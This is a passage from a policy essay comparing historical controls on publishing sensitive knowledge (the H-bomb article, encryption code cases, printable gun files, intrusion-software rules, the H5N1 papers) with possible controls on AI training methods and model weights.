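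The injunction had lasted less than six months, and the lawsuit may have done more than the article to convince people that Morland was right. Without the affidavits, a foreign weapons designer would have had little reason to trust an outsider's article in a small American magazine. In the excerpts that the magazine printed as *The United States vs. The Progressive*, one expert stated that certain lines described, very qualitatively, the idea behind the first successful American hydrogen bomb, and another found a significant amount of properly classified information. When Warren refused to treat press reports as disclosures, he quoted an earlier ruling that readers trust an official's word more than a rumour, and the government's lawsuit amounted to an official's word. According to the press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, officials also came to suspect that someone had leaked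 information from the government's secret court filings.

If a government says nothing about an article, readers can't be sure the article is right, but it can circulate. Under a content test, the only alternative may be to object, and officials can't tell a publisher which paragraphs to remove without revealing which ones matter.

### What three physicists designed from open sources

Livermore had already run a secret test called the Nth Country Experiment, named for the worry that some unknown further country would join the nuclear powers. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know whether a few physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could design one using only unclassified technology.

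The National Security Archive (2025), a group in Washington that publishes declassified records, has reconstructed the work. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in the spring of 1964, having recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. They had to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow might give away an answer.

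The laboratory had planned for one year, but the project took three, with the physicists working part-time. They chose the more difficult of the two types of bomb the United States built in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. By the end of 1966 the physicists had a final design, reportedly with enough detail for a machine shop to make the device. The device was too big for a missile but would fit in an aeroplane or a truck.

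Nobody built the design, and its "test" in April 1967 was hypothetical. The two remaining physicists learned the result only after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of Hiroshima. His verdict was an expert's opinion of a design on paper.

The experiment also left out the most expensive part of the job, since the physicists assumed that their imaginary country had plutonium, laboratories and factories. An appendix to their report put the cost of a plutonium plant at about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run it. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, since Livermore chose its staff strictly and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The result also doesn't transfer easily to Morland's subject, because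 the team designed an ordinary atomic bomb and saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

The experiment supports the government's point about synthesis, however. The three men used only public sources, yet they needed security clearances because anything they worked out would be born secret. When the Department of Energy released their report decades later, its reviewers blacked out even the bibliography of publicly available sources. A weapons designer with that list would have known which few of many thousands of publications were worth reading.

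### What a blueprint leaves out

However, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of real weapons programmes to argue, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. They concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense, and a later generation would have to redo much of the inventing.

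Their best evidence is how long the Soviet Union took to copy the American atomic bomb, even with stolen information. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary, recounts that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, and set out simply to copy the bomb, but it still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with the help of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and also took longer than the original project.

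A lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of these delays, since the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country that the war had wrecked. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Michael Dennis, 2013) gives a cleaner example. When the United States opened Livermore in 1952, its designers had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos and enough money and material, yet their first two test devices fizzled. This example is also imperfect, because the designers were deliberately trying something new.

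Dennis nevertheless thinks that missing skills make a weapons programme slower and more expensive but don't stop it. He also argues that tacit knowledge can end up built into ordinary equipment. PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, once required a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine to do it. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude nuclear device fairly quickly. This partly reconciles their argument with the Livermore experiment, which produced a large, basic design that nobody had to manufacture. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, still counts the loss of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

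Their argument also covers knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into explicit form. This definition includes gaps like Muon's missing weight decay, which a good paper can fill.

### No Restricted Data for AI

No US law makes AI research secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Ordinary classification applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it could cover a training method from a military contract but not one that a private laboratory developed on its own. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 comes closer, since it lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret even if she never took public money. But a company can avoid such an order by keeping its method as a trade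 secret instead of applying for a patent.

Congress would find it hard to write an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act. A law covering "all data concerning the design of AI models" would include textbooks, PyTorch and students' homework. A narrower law would have to name the methods that matter, and competitors could learn from the list what to copy, much as readers learned from the lawsuit that Morland was right. Congress would also be acting later than it did with the bomb. When it created Restricted Data in 1946, the American government controlled most of what its scientists knew about making bombs, whereas companies and universities in several countries hold the knowledge of how to train AI models and have already published a lot of it. Stopping people from piecing together sensitive information from public sources would be at least as hard, because AI models can now do some of the collecting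 and combining that Morland did by hand.

The nuclear rules were also backed by a physical barrier that an AI rule might lack. Anyone who learned the secret of the hydrogen bomb still needed scarce material and an industry to process it, and the National Security Archive considers access to such material the greatest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips. They are an obstacle to the largest training runs, but businesses buy and rent them every day, and running a finished model takes far fewer. Know-how also gets built into software quickly, as when Moonshot's correction to Muon became an option in PyTorch.

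Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, has claimed that Biden administration officials were prepared to go much further than any existing rule. He told the journalist Bari Weiss in a December 2024 podcast interview that they had said the government classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. This is one man's account of a private conversation. The administration's public advice was more permissive. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended against restricting the release of model weights at that time.

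The comparison with physics is also exaggerated. Restricted Data covered weapons and nuclear material, but the Livermore physicists could still read a large open literature on nuclear physics, explosives, shock waves and reactors. Mathematics would be harder to close off. The Newton–Schulz loop in Muon is a variant of a method that Günther Schulz published in 1933. Officials could at most have classified the discovery that the method helps train neural networks, which is now public too.

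## Encryption code, printable guns and hacking tools

In the 1970s, American officials who wanted to slow the spread of encryption first tried to restrict ideas, as the nuclear authorities had. By the late 1990s they no longer tried to control papers and books and restricted only files that a computer could use, which replaced a test of content with a test of form. Later rules on printable guns defined the form test more precisely, but a control on hacking tools ran into problems because defenders needed the same ready-to-run material as attackers.

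Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign governments' codes and protects American ones. Until the 1970s it had advanced encryption methods largely to itself, but then university researchers began to publish strong methods of their own. The agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or notice weaknesses in the codes they already used.

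### A warning to cryptographers

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, was planning a symposium at Cornell University that included several papers on encryption. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that a member named Joseph Meyer, who worked for the NSA but gave only his home address, wrote to warn that the speakers and the society might face prosecution under the arms export law.

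The society went ahead, and faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them. Pierce (1984) reports in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that Stanford's lawyers had told one student the university might not pay for his defence, although it would pay for a professor's. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's director, later cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

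The threat was plausible because the ITAR's definition of technical data then covered any unclassified information that someone could use, or adapt for use, in making an item on the US Munitions List, which included encryption devices. A federal appeals court remarked in 1978 that even the basic principles of the diesel engine would count as technical data, because army trucks were on the list. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded in an internal memorandum that the ITAR was an unconstitutional prior restraint when it stopped private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The memorandum was not binding, and the State Department kept the rules.

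The government also used the Invention Secrecy Act. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents. It didn't explain why, how long the order would last, or whether he could appeal.

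Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they wanted to sell. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, government files later showed that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the NSA was responsible for the order. The inventors took their story to the journal *Science*, and Senator Warren Magnuson protested on their behalf. The government rescinded Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. If a cryptographer had published a paper without applying for a patent, the Patent Office would have had no application to act on.

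### Sending papers to the agency

The agency also wanted a say in research funding. In 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of academic science, that publishing the probable results of two proposals would seriously harm national security. The proposals came from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, a widely used encryption method. The foundation funded both men anyway, but Adleman's grant let it hold back potentially classifiable results for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, objected to that wording and negotiated its own. The institute already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

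At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up a study group of nine people, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and so couldn't judge how much secrecy the agency needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary system in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would promptly return each manuscript with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the agency's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could decline to take part or to follow the agency's requests.

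Davida, a member of the study group, dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and that voluntary review could lead to compulsory review.

By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers in this way. It found security problems in two and settled both with the authors. Wallerstein puts the field's whole output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so it is hard to accept Pierce's 1984 argument that the system had failed. Pierce quoted a remark that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the system was still running in the mid-1990s, that the agency had asked for only a few changes, and that academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm.

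That record shows the system was tolerable, but not that it protected any secrets. A voluntary system offers little protection against the one paper that matters most. The agency itself worried that someone who made a radical breakthrough might not submit the "blockbuster" paper, or might submit it when journal reviewers already had copies.

Wallerstein also doubted that other fields could copy the arrangement. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they produced very few problem papers. The NSA also used cryptography every day and understood it. AI research has none of these advantages. A single large AI conference now receives tens of thousands of submissions a year, and no government office understands AI as well as the NSA understands cryptography.

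### The same code in a book and on a disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. Part Five of the book contains the source code of several encryption programs. Source code is program text that people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into object code, the instructions the machine carries out.

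The decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996) records that the State Department ruled the book outside its jurisdiction on 2 March. The department's ruling expressly did not cover the diskettes that readers could order from the author. A week later Karn asked about a diskette holding the source code printed in Part Five, and the department classified it as a defence article. Its explanation, reproduced by the digital-rights group EFF, was that each listing was in its own file and had "the capability of being easily compiled". Someone with only the book would first have had to type the code in.

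So the department's distinction depended on whether someone had to type in the programs. A foreign government could hire a typist, and once one person had typed them correctly, everyone else could copy the file. The control hindered hobbyists more than the foreign intelligence services that officials worried about.

Karn sued, and lost in March 1996. Judge Charles Richey assumed without deciding that source code was speech. He held that the government could still control the diskette because its concern was how easily foreigners could use the code to hide their messages, regardless of what ideas the code expressed. The government's lawyers had pointed out that Karn's own application said the diskette was for people who wanted to add encryption to their products; anyone who only wanted to read the code could buy the book.

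Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician in California, had more success. He wanted to publish the source code of an encryption method he had invented. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), Judge Patel held that the licensing requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. By then President Clinton had ordered most civilian encryption transferred from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Bernstein amended his complaint, and Patel ruled for him again in 1997.

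A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. Judge Fletcher wrote for the majority that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to state their hypotheses precisely, test them and review each other's work. The majority left open whether object code could also be speech, because the parties had given no evidence of anyone using it to express ideas. The dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool". He wrote that a professor might share it to show colleagues what he had built, but that its ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

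Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Commerce officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy of the controlled programs. In July 1998 Judge James Gwin ruled against him because he found that people mostly export encryption source code to transfer a function and only occasionally to communicate an idea. Karn's case was still open after an appeal, and his lawyers at Venable (1998) had to tell the court hearing it that Gwin had expressly disagreed with the California judge.

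Junger won his appeal in April 2000. The appeals court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It treated all source code as speech and held that what the code does on a computer matters only when a court decides how much regulation to allow. The court chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

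A fourth case shows that the victory might have been worth little. In 2001 another appeals court considered a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges accepted that programmers communicate through code, in source or object form, but they upheld the ban on distributing the program because the law restricted it only for its ability to make a computer decrypt a disc.

### What remains of the encryption controls

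No appeals court gave a final ruling on whether the encryption rules were constitutional, because the government relaxed them first. The appeals court in Bernstein's case had withdrawn its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, it then sent the case back to the lower court in April 2000, after new rules had loosened the control of open-source encryption. Bernstein argued unsuccessfully that the new rules were still too burdensome.

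In 1996, most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the Munitions List. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each further bit doubles the number, so the limit kept exported products weak enough to break by trying every key. In December 1996 the Commerce Department exempted printed source code from its new rules but reserved the option of controlling books that a computer could scan. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, carried its source code out of the United States as more than 6,000 printed pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and put the program online. In January 2000 the department let people post encryption source code for anyone to download, as long as they told officials where it was. American companies had complained for years that they were losing customers to foreign competitors, and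 their complaints probably influenced the decision at least as much as the lawsuits did.

A remnant of the controls survives in § 734.7(b) of the EAR. According to the eCFR, published encryption software under entry 5D002 of the Commerce Control List remains subject to the regulations, except for object code whose source code is also public and meets the conditions of § 742.15(b), which exempts the source code too. Since 2021, authors have had to notify officials only if the program uses a proprietary or unpublished encryption method.

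If a company posts a free program under that entry but keeps its source code secret, the program is still subject to the EAR, even though anyone can download it. If the company also posts the source code and meets the conditions, neither version is subject to the EAR. This nearly reverses the ruling on Karn's diskette, because the ready-to-run version is now free of these controls when the readable version is posted with it. Either way, companies can export most encryption software without an individual licence.

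### A file ready for the machine

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns, including the Liberator, a plastic single-shot pistol that people can make with a 3D printer. The pistol has no serial number, so police can't trace it. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take its files down, and the company sued. After the two sides settled in 2018, several states went to court to block publication. In January 2020 the federal government moved many ordinary firearms from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. The EAR normally don't control published information, so anyone could then have freed a gun file from control by posting it. To prevent this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an exception, § 734.7(c).

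The exception covers software or technology for producing a listed firearm, or its frame or receiver (the main body, which holds the working parts). It applies to files posted on the internet that are "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool, 3D printer or similar equipment that uses them to produce any of these items. Such a file remains subject to the EAR no matter how many people have downloaded it. One of the two file formats given as examples in the text is G-code, a list of commands such as "move the tool 10 millimetres to the left".

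This exception is the clearest legal definition of deployable material among the rules that govern publication, because it specifies the product, the machine and how much work remains for the recipient. An official can settle most cases by giving the file to a technician with a printer, without judging how original the design is, what its author intended or whether it states a general principle. The exception also leaves a lot of information free, such as a book on gunsmithing, a drawing with measurements or an essay on the Liberator's design, because none of these is ready for insertion into a machine.

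The definition's other example, AMF, is a format that describes an object's shape. Most printers can't print directly from a shape, so the user first runs a program called a slicer, which cuts the shape into layers and writes the printer's commands. BIS therefore treats a file as ready even though software must still convert it, presumably because the conversion takes only a few clicks. The exception doesn't specify how much automatic conversion a file can need and still count as ready.

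In November 2018, New Jersey passed a broader law, which made it a crime to give anyone in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts, unless the recipient is a licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers computer-aided design (CAD) files, which Defense Distributed describes as not yet ready for a printer. The company objected that a file one programmer can use may be useless to another, so no publisher could know what the law prohibited.

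On 12 February 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for the state in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) found the law clear enough because guilt depends on what the file can do, regardless of the recipient's skill. She also rejected the company's argument that all code is speech. She wrote that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent, so anyone who wants First Amendment protection must show that the regulation burdens the communication of ideas. She rejected the comparison of code to a musical score because code, unlike a score, can make something purely practical happen merely by being written.

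Under Krause's approach, a court looks at whether the code is source or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it expresses, if anything. These factors go beyond the code's form, so the same file might count as speech when one engineer sends it to another for criticism, and as a tool when a customer feeds it to a printer. The court never decided whether the gun files were speech. The company's complaint listed many file types without explaining which ones could program a printer or what ideas they conveyed, and the company declined a chance to add those details.

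In April the court refused to rehear the case. Defense Distributed (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", claiming that the appeals courts now disagree. According to the Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but filed a response on 25 November after the Court requested one. At the start of December the Court had not announced whether it would take the case.

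### Bug reports that contain an attack

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added a control on hacking tools, mainly because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software, roughly, as software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections, and then takes or alters data or makes the device run an outsider's instructions. The control covered the systems for creating, delivering and commanding intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

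Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on technology. Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a phone made in South Korea. To convince the manufacturer, she writes a short program that breaks into the phone, and she explains how it gets past the defences. Her explanation is also information for developing intrusion software, and sending it to South Korea is an export. Under the rules BIS proposed in May 2015, she might have needed a licence to warn the manufacturer, and a company might have needed one to discuss such a flaw with its own foreign engineers.

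The exemption for published information made the problem worse, because the researcher could have posted the whole attack on a public website without a licence but might have needed one to warn the manufacturer privately. A private warning gives the manufacturer time to fix the flaw before criminals learn of it.

BIS received hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and didn't put its proposal into force. The United States took the issue back to the other members, and in December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyberattack response. The exemptions cover only exchanges with people or organisations responsible for repairing the flaw or handling the incident, or for coordinating that work. American rules with these exemptions took effect in March 2022.

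The program that proves the flaw to the manufacturer is the same one a criminal would use, so a test based on form could not have solved this problem. The members instead based the exemption on why the exchange takes place and who the recipient is. This works fairly well for software flaws, because each product usually has a manufacturer who can repair it. A cheaper way to train AI models is not a flaw that a manufacturer can repair, so a similar exemption would have no obvious recipient.

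### Weights, training code and papers

Among AI materials, model weights fit the gun exception best, because a suitable machine can run them as they are. Weights are also harder to defend as speech than source code, since nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea. It is unclear how a court would treat them, and the same question applies to the US government's June 2026 licence order on two Anthropic models.

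Training code fits the comparison less well. Moonshot's released code is ready to run, but its output depends on the data and computing power the user supplies. The Liberator's file produces the same pistol every time from a small amount of plastic, while the same training program could produce a toy model on one graphics card or a leading model in a large data centre.

The gun exception is also clear because everyone knows roughly what a firearm is. An AI version would have to name a product, but general training software can produce many. PyTorch's version of Muon can train either a spam filter or a frontier model, so a rule against code "for producing advanced AI models" could cover PyTorch itself. BIS could write a narrower rule covering only complete training packages: the code, settings and data needed to reproduce one listed model. Developers could then publish Muon in any form, while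 the complete package for a particular expensive model would remain controlled.

A paper with formulas is outside any form test because a person has to turn it into a program. AI agents are starting to take over that step. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. An agent that can read a paper and return working code does for English roughly what a compiler does for source code. The State Department's rule on Karn's diskette depended on the labour of typing, and the PGP volunteers showed that scanners and patience could replace most of it. An agent could also replace much of the skill needed to turn a paper into a program. Experiments on how often agents can do this with real papers have had mixed results so far.

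Fletcher anticipated a version of this problem in 1999. The government had argued that source code lost its protection because it could direct a computer. She replied that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government unlimited power to restrain speech in advance. Her opinion has no force as precedent, but her argument applies even more strongly to a machine that can follow a scientific paper.

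Regulators could treat a document as ready to run whenever common software can convert it, as BIS already does with AMF files. As agents improved, the controls would then spread from code to papers even if the rules stayed the same, and would restrict the ordinary scientific prose that American courts protect most strongly. Covering only listed file formats would keep the rule clear and leave papers unrestricted, but a recipient with a capable agent would lose little by receiving only the paper. Companies that host agents could also make them refuse certain conversions, but this wouldn't stop anyone who runs an agent on their own machine.

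An agent also can't copy out details that a paper leaves out. It could write a working optimizer in minutes from the early description of Muon, but it would still need to run experiments on large models to discover the missing weight decay. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. Weights are as easy to copy as any other file once they get out, but nobody can produce them from a paper without chips and electricity. For a recipient who has only the paper, the main obstacle would be the price of the training run, which the halved-cost method cuts in half.

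## Biology papers with methods withheld: bird flu in 2012 and AI-designed toxins in 2025

Biologists with a worrying result have sometimes tried to publish the conclusions without the methods, which applies a content test within a single paper. In December 2011 the US government asked two teams of flu researchers to do this. It dropped the request four months later, partly because nobody had found a way to get the methods to the scientists who needed them. In 2025 a team led from Microsoft withheld some of the data and code behind a paper on AI-designed toxins, and an outside organisation agreed to pass them on to approved readers.

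### What the advisory board wanted removed

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that circulates in poultry and occasionally infects people. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, puts the death rate among confirmed human cases at about 53%, but the rate among everyone infected is probably much lower. The virus doesn't spread easily from person to person, and virologists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. By 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team had each produced a form of the virus that passed through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka to *Nature*.

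The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that had funded Fouchier's research, sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts. The board had faced a similar choice in 2005 over two papers on the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, and had agreed that they should be published.

This time the board advised against full publication. Its advice, reproduced in Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, was that the journals could publish the conclusions but not the experimental details and mutation data that would let someone repeat the work. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) followed on 20 December. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) described the government's request to the journals as unprecedented.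 The journals could have refused it.

The board's cut would have removed some of the most useful parts of the papers. A laboratory that tests sick poultry needs the list of mutations to recognise a dangerous strain that has arisen naturally, though it doesn't need to know how to make the virus. Fouchier argued that early detection might let health workers stamp out the strain, or at least give them extra months to test vaccines and drugs. Other virologists also needed the details to check the two teams' findings.

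### Why nobody could choose the readers

The government planned to send the full details privately to people with a legitimate need for them. In the December statement reproduced by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2012), officials promised "secure access" through a mechanism they were still working out. The editors of both journals insisted that responsible flu researchers be able to get the details. Bruce Alberts of *Science* later said that full publication was his journal's default because no such mechanism existed.

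US export rules were one obstacle to withholding the methods, because unpublished methods would have fallen under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an article about a later dispute over horsepox research, argues that these controls would have kept the information from public-health partners abroad. It overstates the problem by implying that all unpublished research needs a licence, since much of it is classed as EAR99, which usually needs none. But export controls do list dangerous flu viruses, so officials would have had to deal with the licensing rules before emailing the methods to laboratories in Asia.

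Withholding the methods also posed a diplomatic problem. In 2011 governments had agreed on a Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share virus samples and expect to benefit from the research. Many of the H5N1 samples came from developing countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) warned on 30 December that year that the new research could undermine the agreement, and a list of approved readers that left out laboratories in the countries that had supplied samples would have increased that risk. Enemark adds that hiding the methods from other governments could lead them to suspect a secret weapons programme.

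Someone would also have had to decide who counted as a responsible researcher. Enemark cites a survey of 127 journal editors in 27 countries. From the results, the researchers predicted that editors would be reluctant to withhold papers without a practical way to identify legitimate readers and reach them. No organisation had that job in 2012.

Sharing the details with a few people did work once. CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* reports that the Dutch government licensed a small group of health experts, under strict conditions, to receive them for a WHO meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. But a two-day, invitation-only meeting is much easier to run than a permanent service for laboratories around the world. The people at the meeting also recommended publishing both papers in full.

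### The board changes its mind

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to communicate Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to communicate the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision. The majority cited new evidence that knowledge of specific mutations could improve surveillance, and said that preparing for pandemics depends on sharing information freely. NIH's director, Francis Collins, had briefed the members on the political problems with redaction. Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* reports that Collins announced on 20 April that the government agreed with the board.

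The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper could enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted the main benefit, because existing surveillance was too poor to spot a highly transmissible virus before it spread. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the details were harmless.

Another consideration was that the virus looked less deadly than people had feared, since none of the ferrets that caught it through the air died. Enemark points out that a milder virus makes publication less risky but also makes the warning less valuable.

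Fouchier and two colleagues argued that anyone with bad intentions could already find published methods for making similar viruses. Enemark replies that a paper also gathers scattered information and explains it clearly, which reduces the time and skill a reader needs. The US government had said much the same about Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article.

### Fouchier's export licence

*Science* was ready to publish Fouchier's paper when, in April 2012, the Dutch ministry responsible for exports told him he needed a licence to send the manuscript outside the EU. EU export rules list highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses and also cover the technology for producing listed items. According to Enemark, no journal manuscript anywhere in Europe had faced such a demand before. Premeditated or severely negligent violations carried a penalty of up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. By the time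 the ministry told Fouchier he needed a licence, the American advisory board had already read two versions of the paper.

Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," he said, as quoted in CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied under protest. The Dutch government (2012) confirmed in a letter to parliament that three ministers had held an international meeting of experts on 23 April and that it had decided four days later to grant the licence. *Science* published the paper in June.

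The medical centre went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence. Its lawyers relied on the two exemptions in the EU rules, for information in the public domain and for "basic scientific research". The rules define the latter as work done mainly to learn "the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts" rather than to reach a particular practical goal. Fouchier's side said that his methods were well known and that he had only wanted to understand how the virus could spread among mammals.

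A district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments on 20 September 2013. It read the exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to stop the spread of weapons. It held that the methods were not in the public domain because Fouchier had gone beyond earlier work by selecting and detailing the necessary genetic changes, and because *Science* was unlikely to have wanted a paper that contained nothing new. On the exemption for basic research, CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the judges considered making H5N1 airborne "a practical goal". They added that researchers can't decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

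The judgment shows how much a purpose test depends on wording. The same experiment can be described as finding out which mutations let H5N1 spread through the air, which is a question about nature, or as making an H5N1 virus that spreads through the air, which is a practical goal. Fouchier had weakened his position by presenting the study as basic research that also had practical benefits for surveillance, vaccines and drugs. Most scientists would have done the same, because their funders want to hear about practical benefits.

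The medical centre appealed, and in mid-2015 the court of appeal in Amsterdam closed the case without deciding whether the research was basic. Fouchier had received his licence, so he had suffered no damage and no longer had a legal interest in the question. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* explains that this annulled the 2013 ruling. That ruling is therefore not a precedent, though the higher court did not say it was wrong. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, concludes from the episode that how far the exemption extends is disputed in both Europe and the United States.

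### How the EU now tells basic research from applied

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) offers researchers non-binding guidance on the same exemptions. It defines the public domain more narrowly than the American rules do. Listed technology is exempt only once it is already public, and an intention to publish is not enough. Posting it without a licence may break the law. New results can rarely meet this condition, so authors who work on listed technology have to rely on the exemption for basic research.

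The guidance suggests two indicators for that exemption, neither of them decisive. One is the technology readiness level, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA invented to rate the maturity of space technology. Aalto University's *Technology Readiness Level (TRL)* explains that at level 1 researchers have observed basic principles, and by level 9 the technology works in actual use. The Commission generally treats results from levels 1 and 2 as basic research, leaves levels 3 and 4 to be decided case by case, and excludes everything above level 4. The other indicator is industry funding. A company that pays for research probably wants a product, and it often reserves the right to review papers or to use the results exclusively for a while.

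Only the controlled passages need a licence, and the Commission says an entire paper will rarely be controlled. In its example, a researcher wants an American journal to publish her article, which contains controlled technology for signal analysers (electronic measuring instruments). A general EU licence covers exports of that technology to the United States, but she can't use it because she knows the journal has readers worldwide. The guidance suggests that she talk to the authorities about amending or omitting the controlled parts, or restricting access to them, before she applies for an individual licence. It leaves each author to find her own way of restricting access.

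The readiness scale would not have settled Fouchier's case. He had demonstrated a result in laboratory animals, which is roughly level 3, where officials have to use their judgement. The scale also measures how close a technology is to practical use, not how much harm it could do. A virus that spreads between ferrets is a long way from being a product, but it could start a pandemic if it escaped. Héau (2025), a researcher at SIPRI, reports that universities and research institutes still struggle to apply export controls and that new EU research-security requirements could make this harder.

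An AI training method would be even harder to place. Jordan's first experiments with Muon on small models might have counted as level 3 or 4, but Moonshot had scaled the method up by the following year, using much the same formulas. A rule based on readiness would have exempted the method for a few months at most. The funding indicator would weigh against exempting nearly everything AI companies do. General training methods don't appear to be on the EU's control list, so nobody has yet had to decide whether they qualify for an exemption.

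### US policy since 2025

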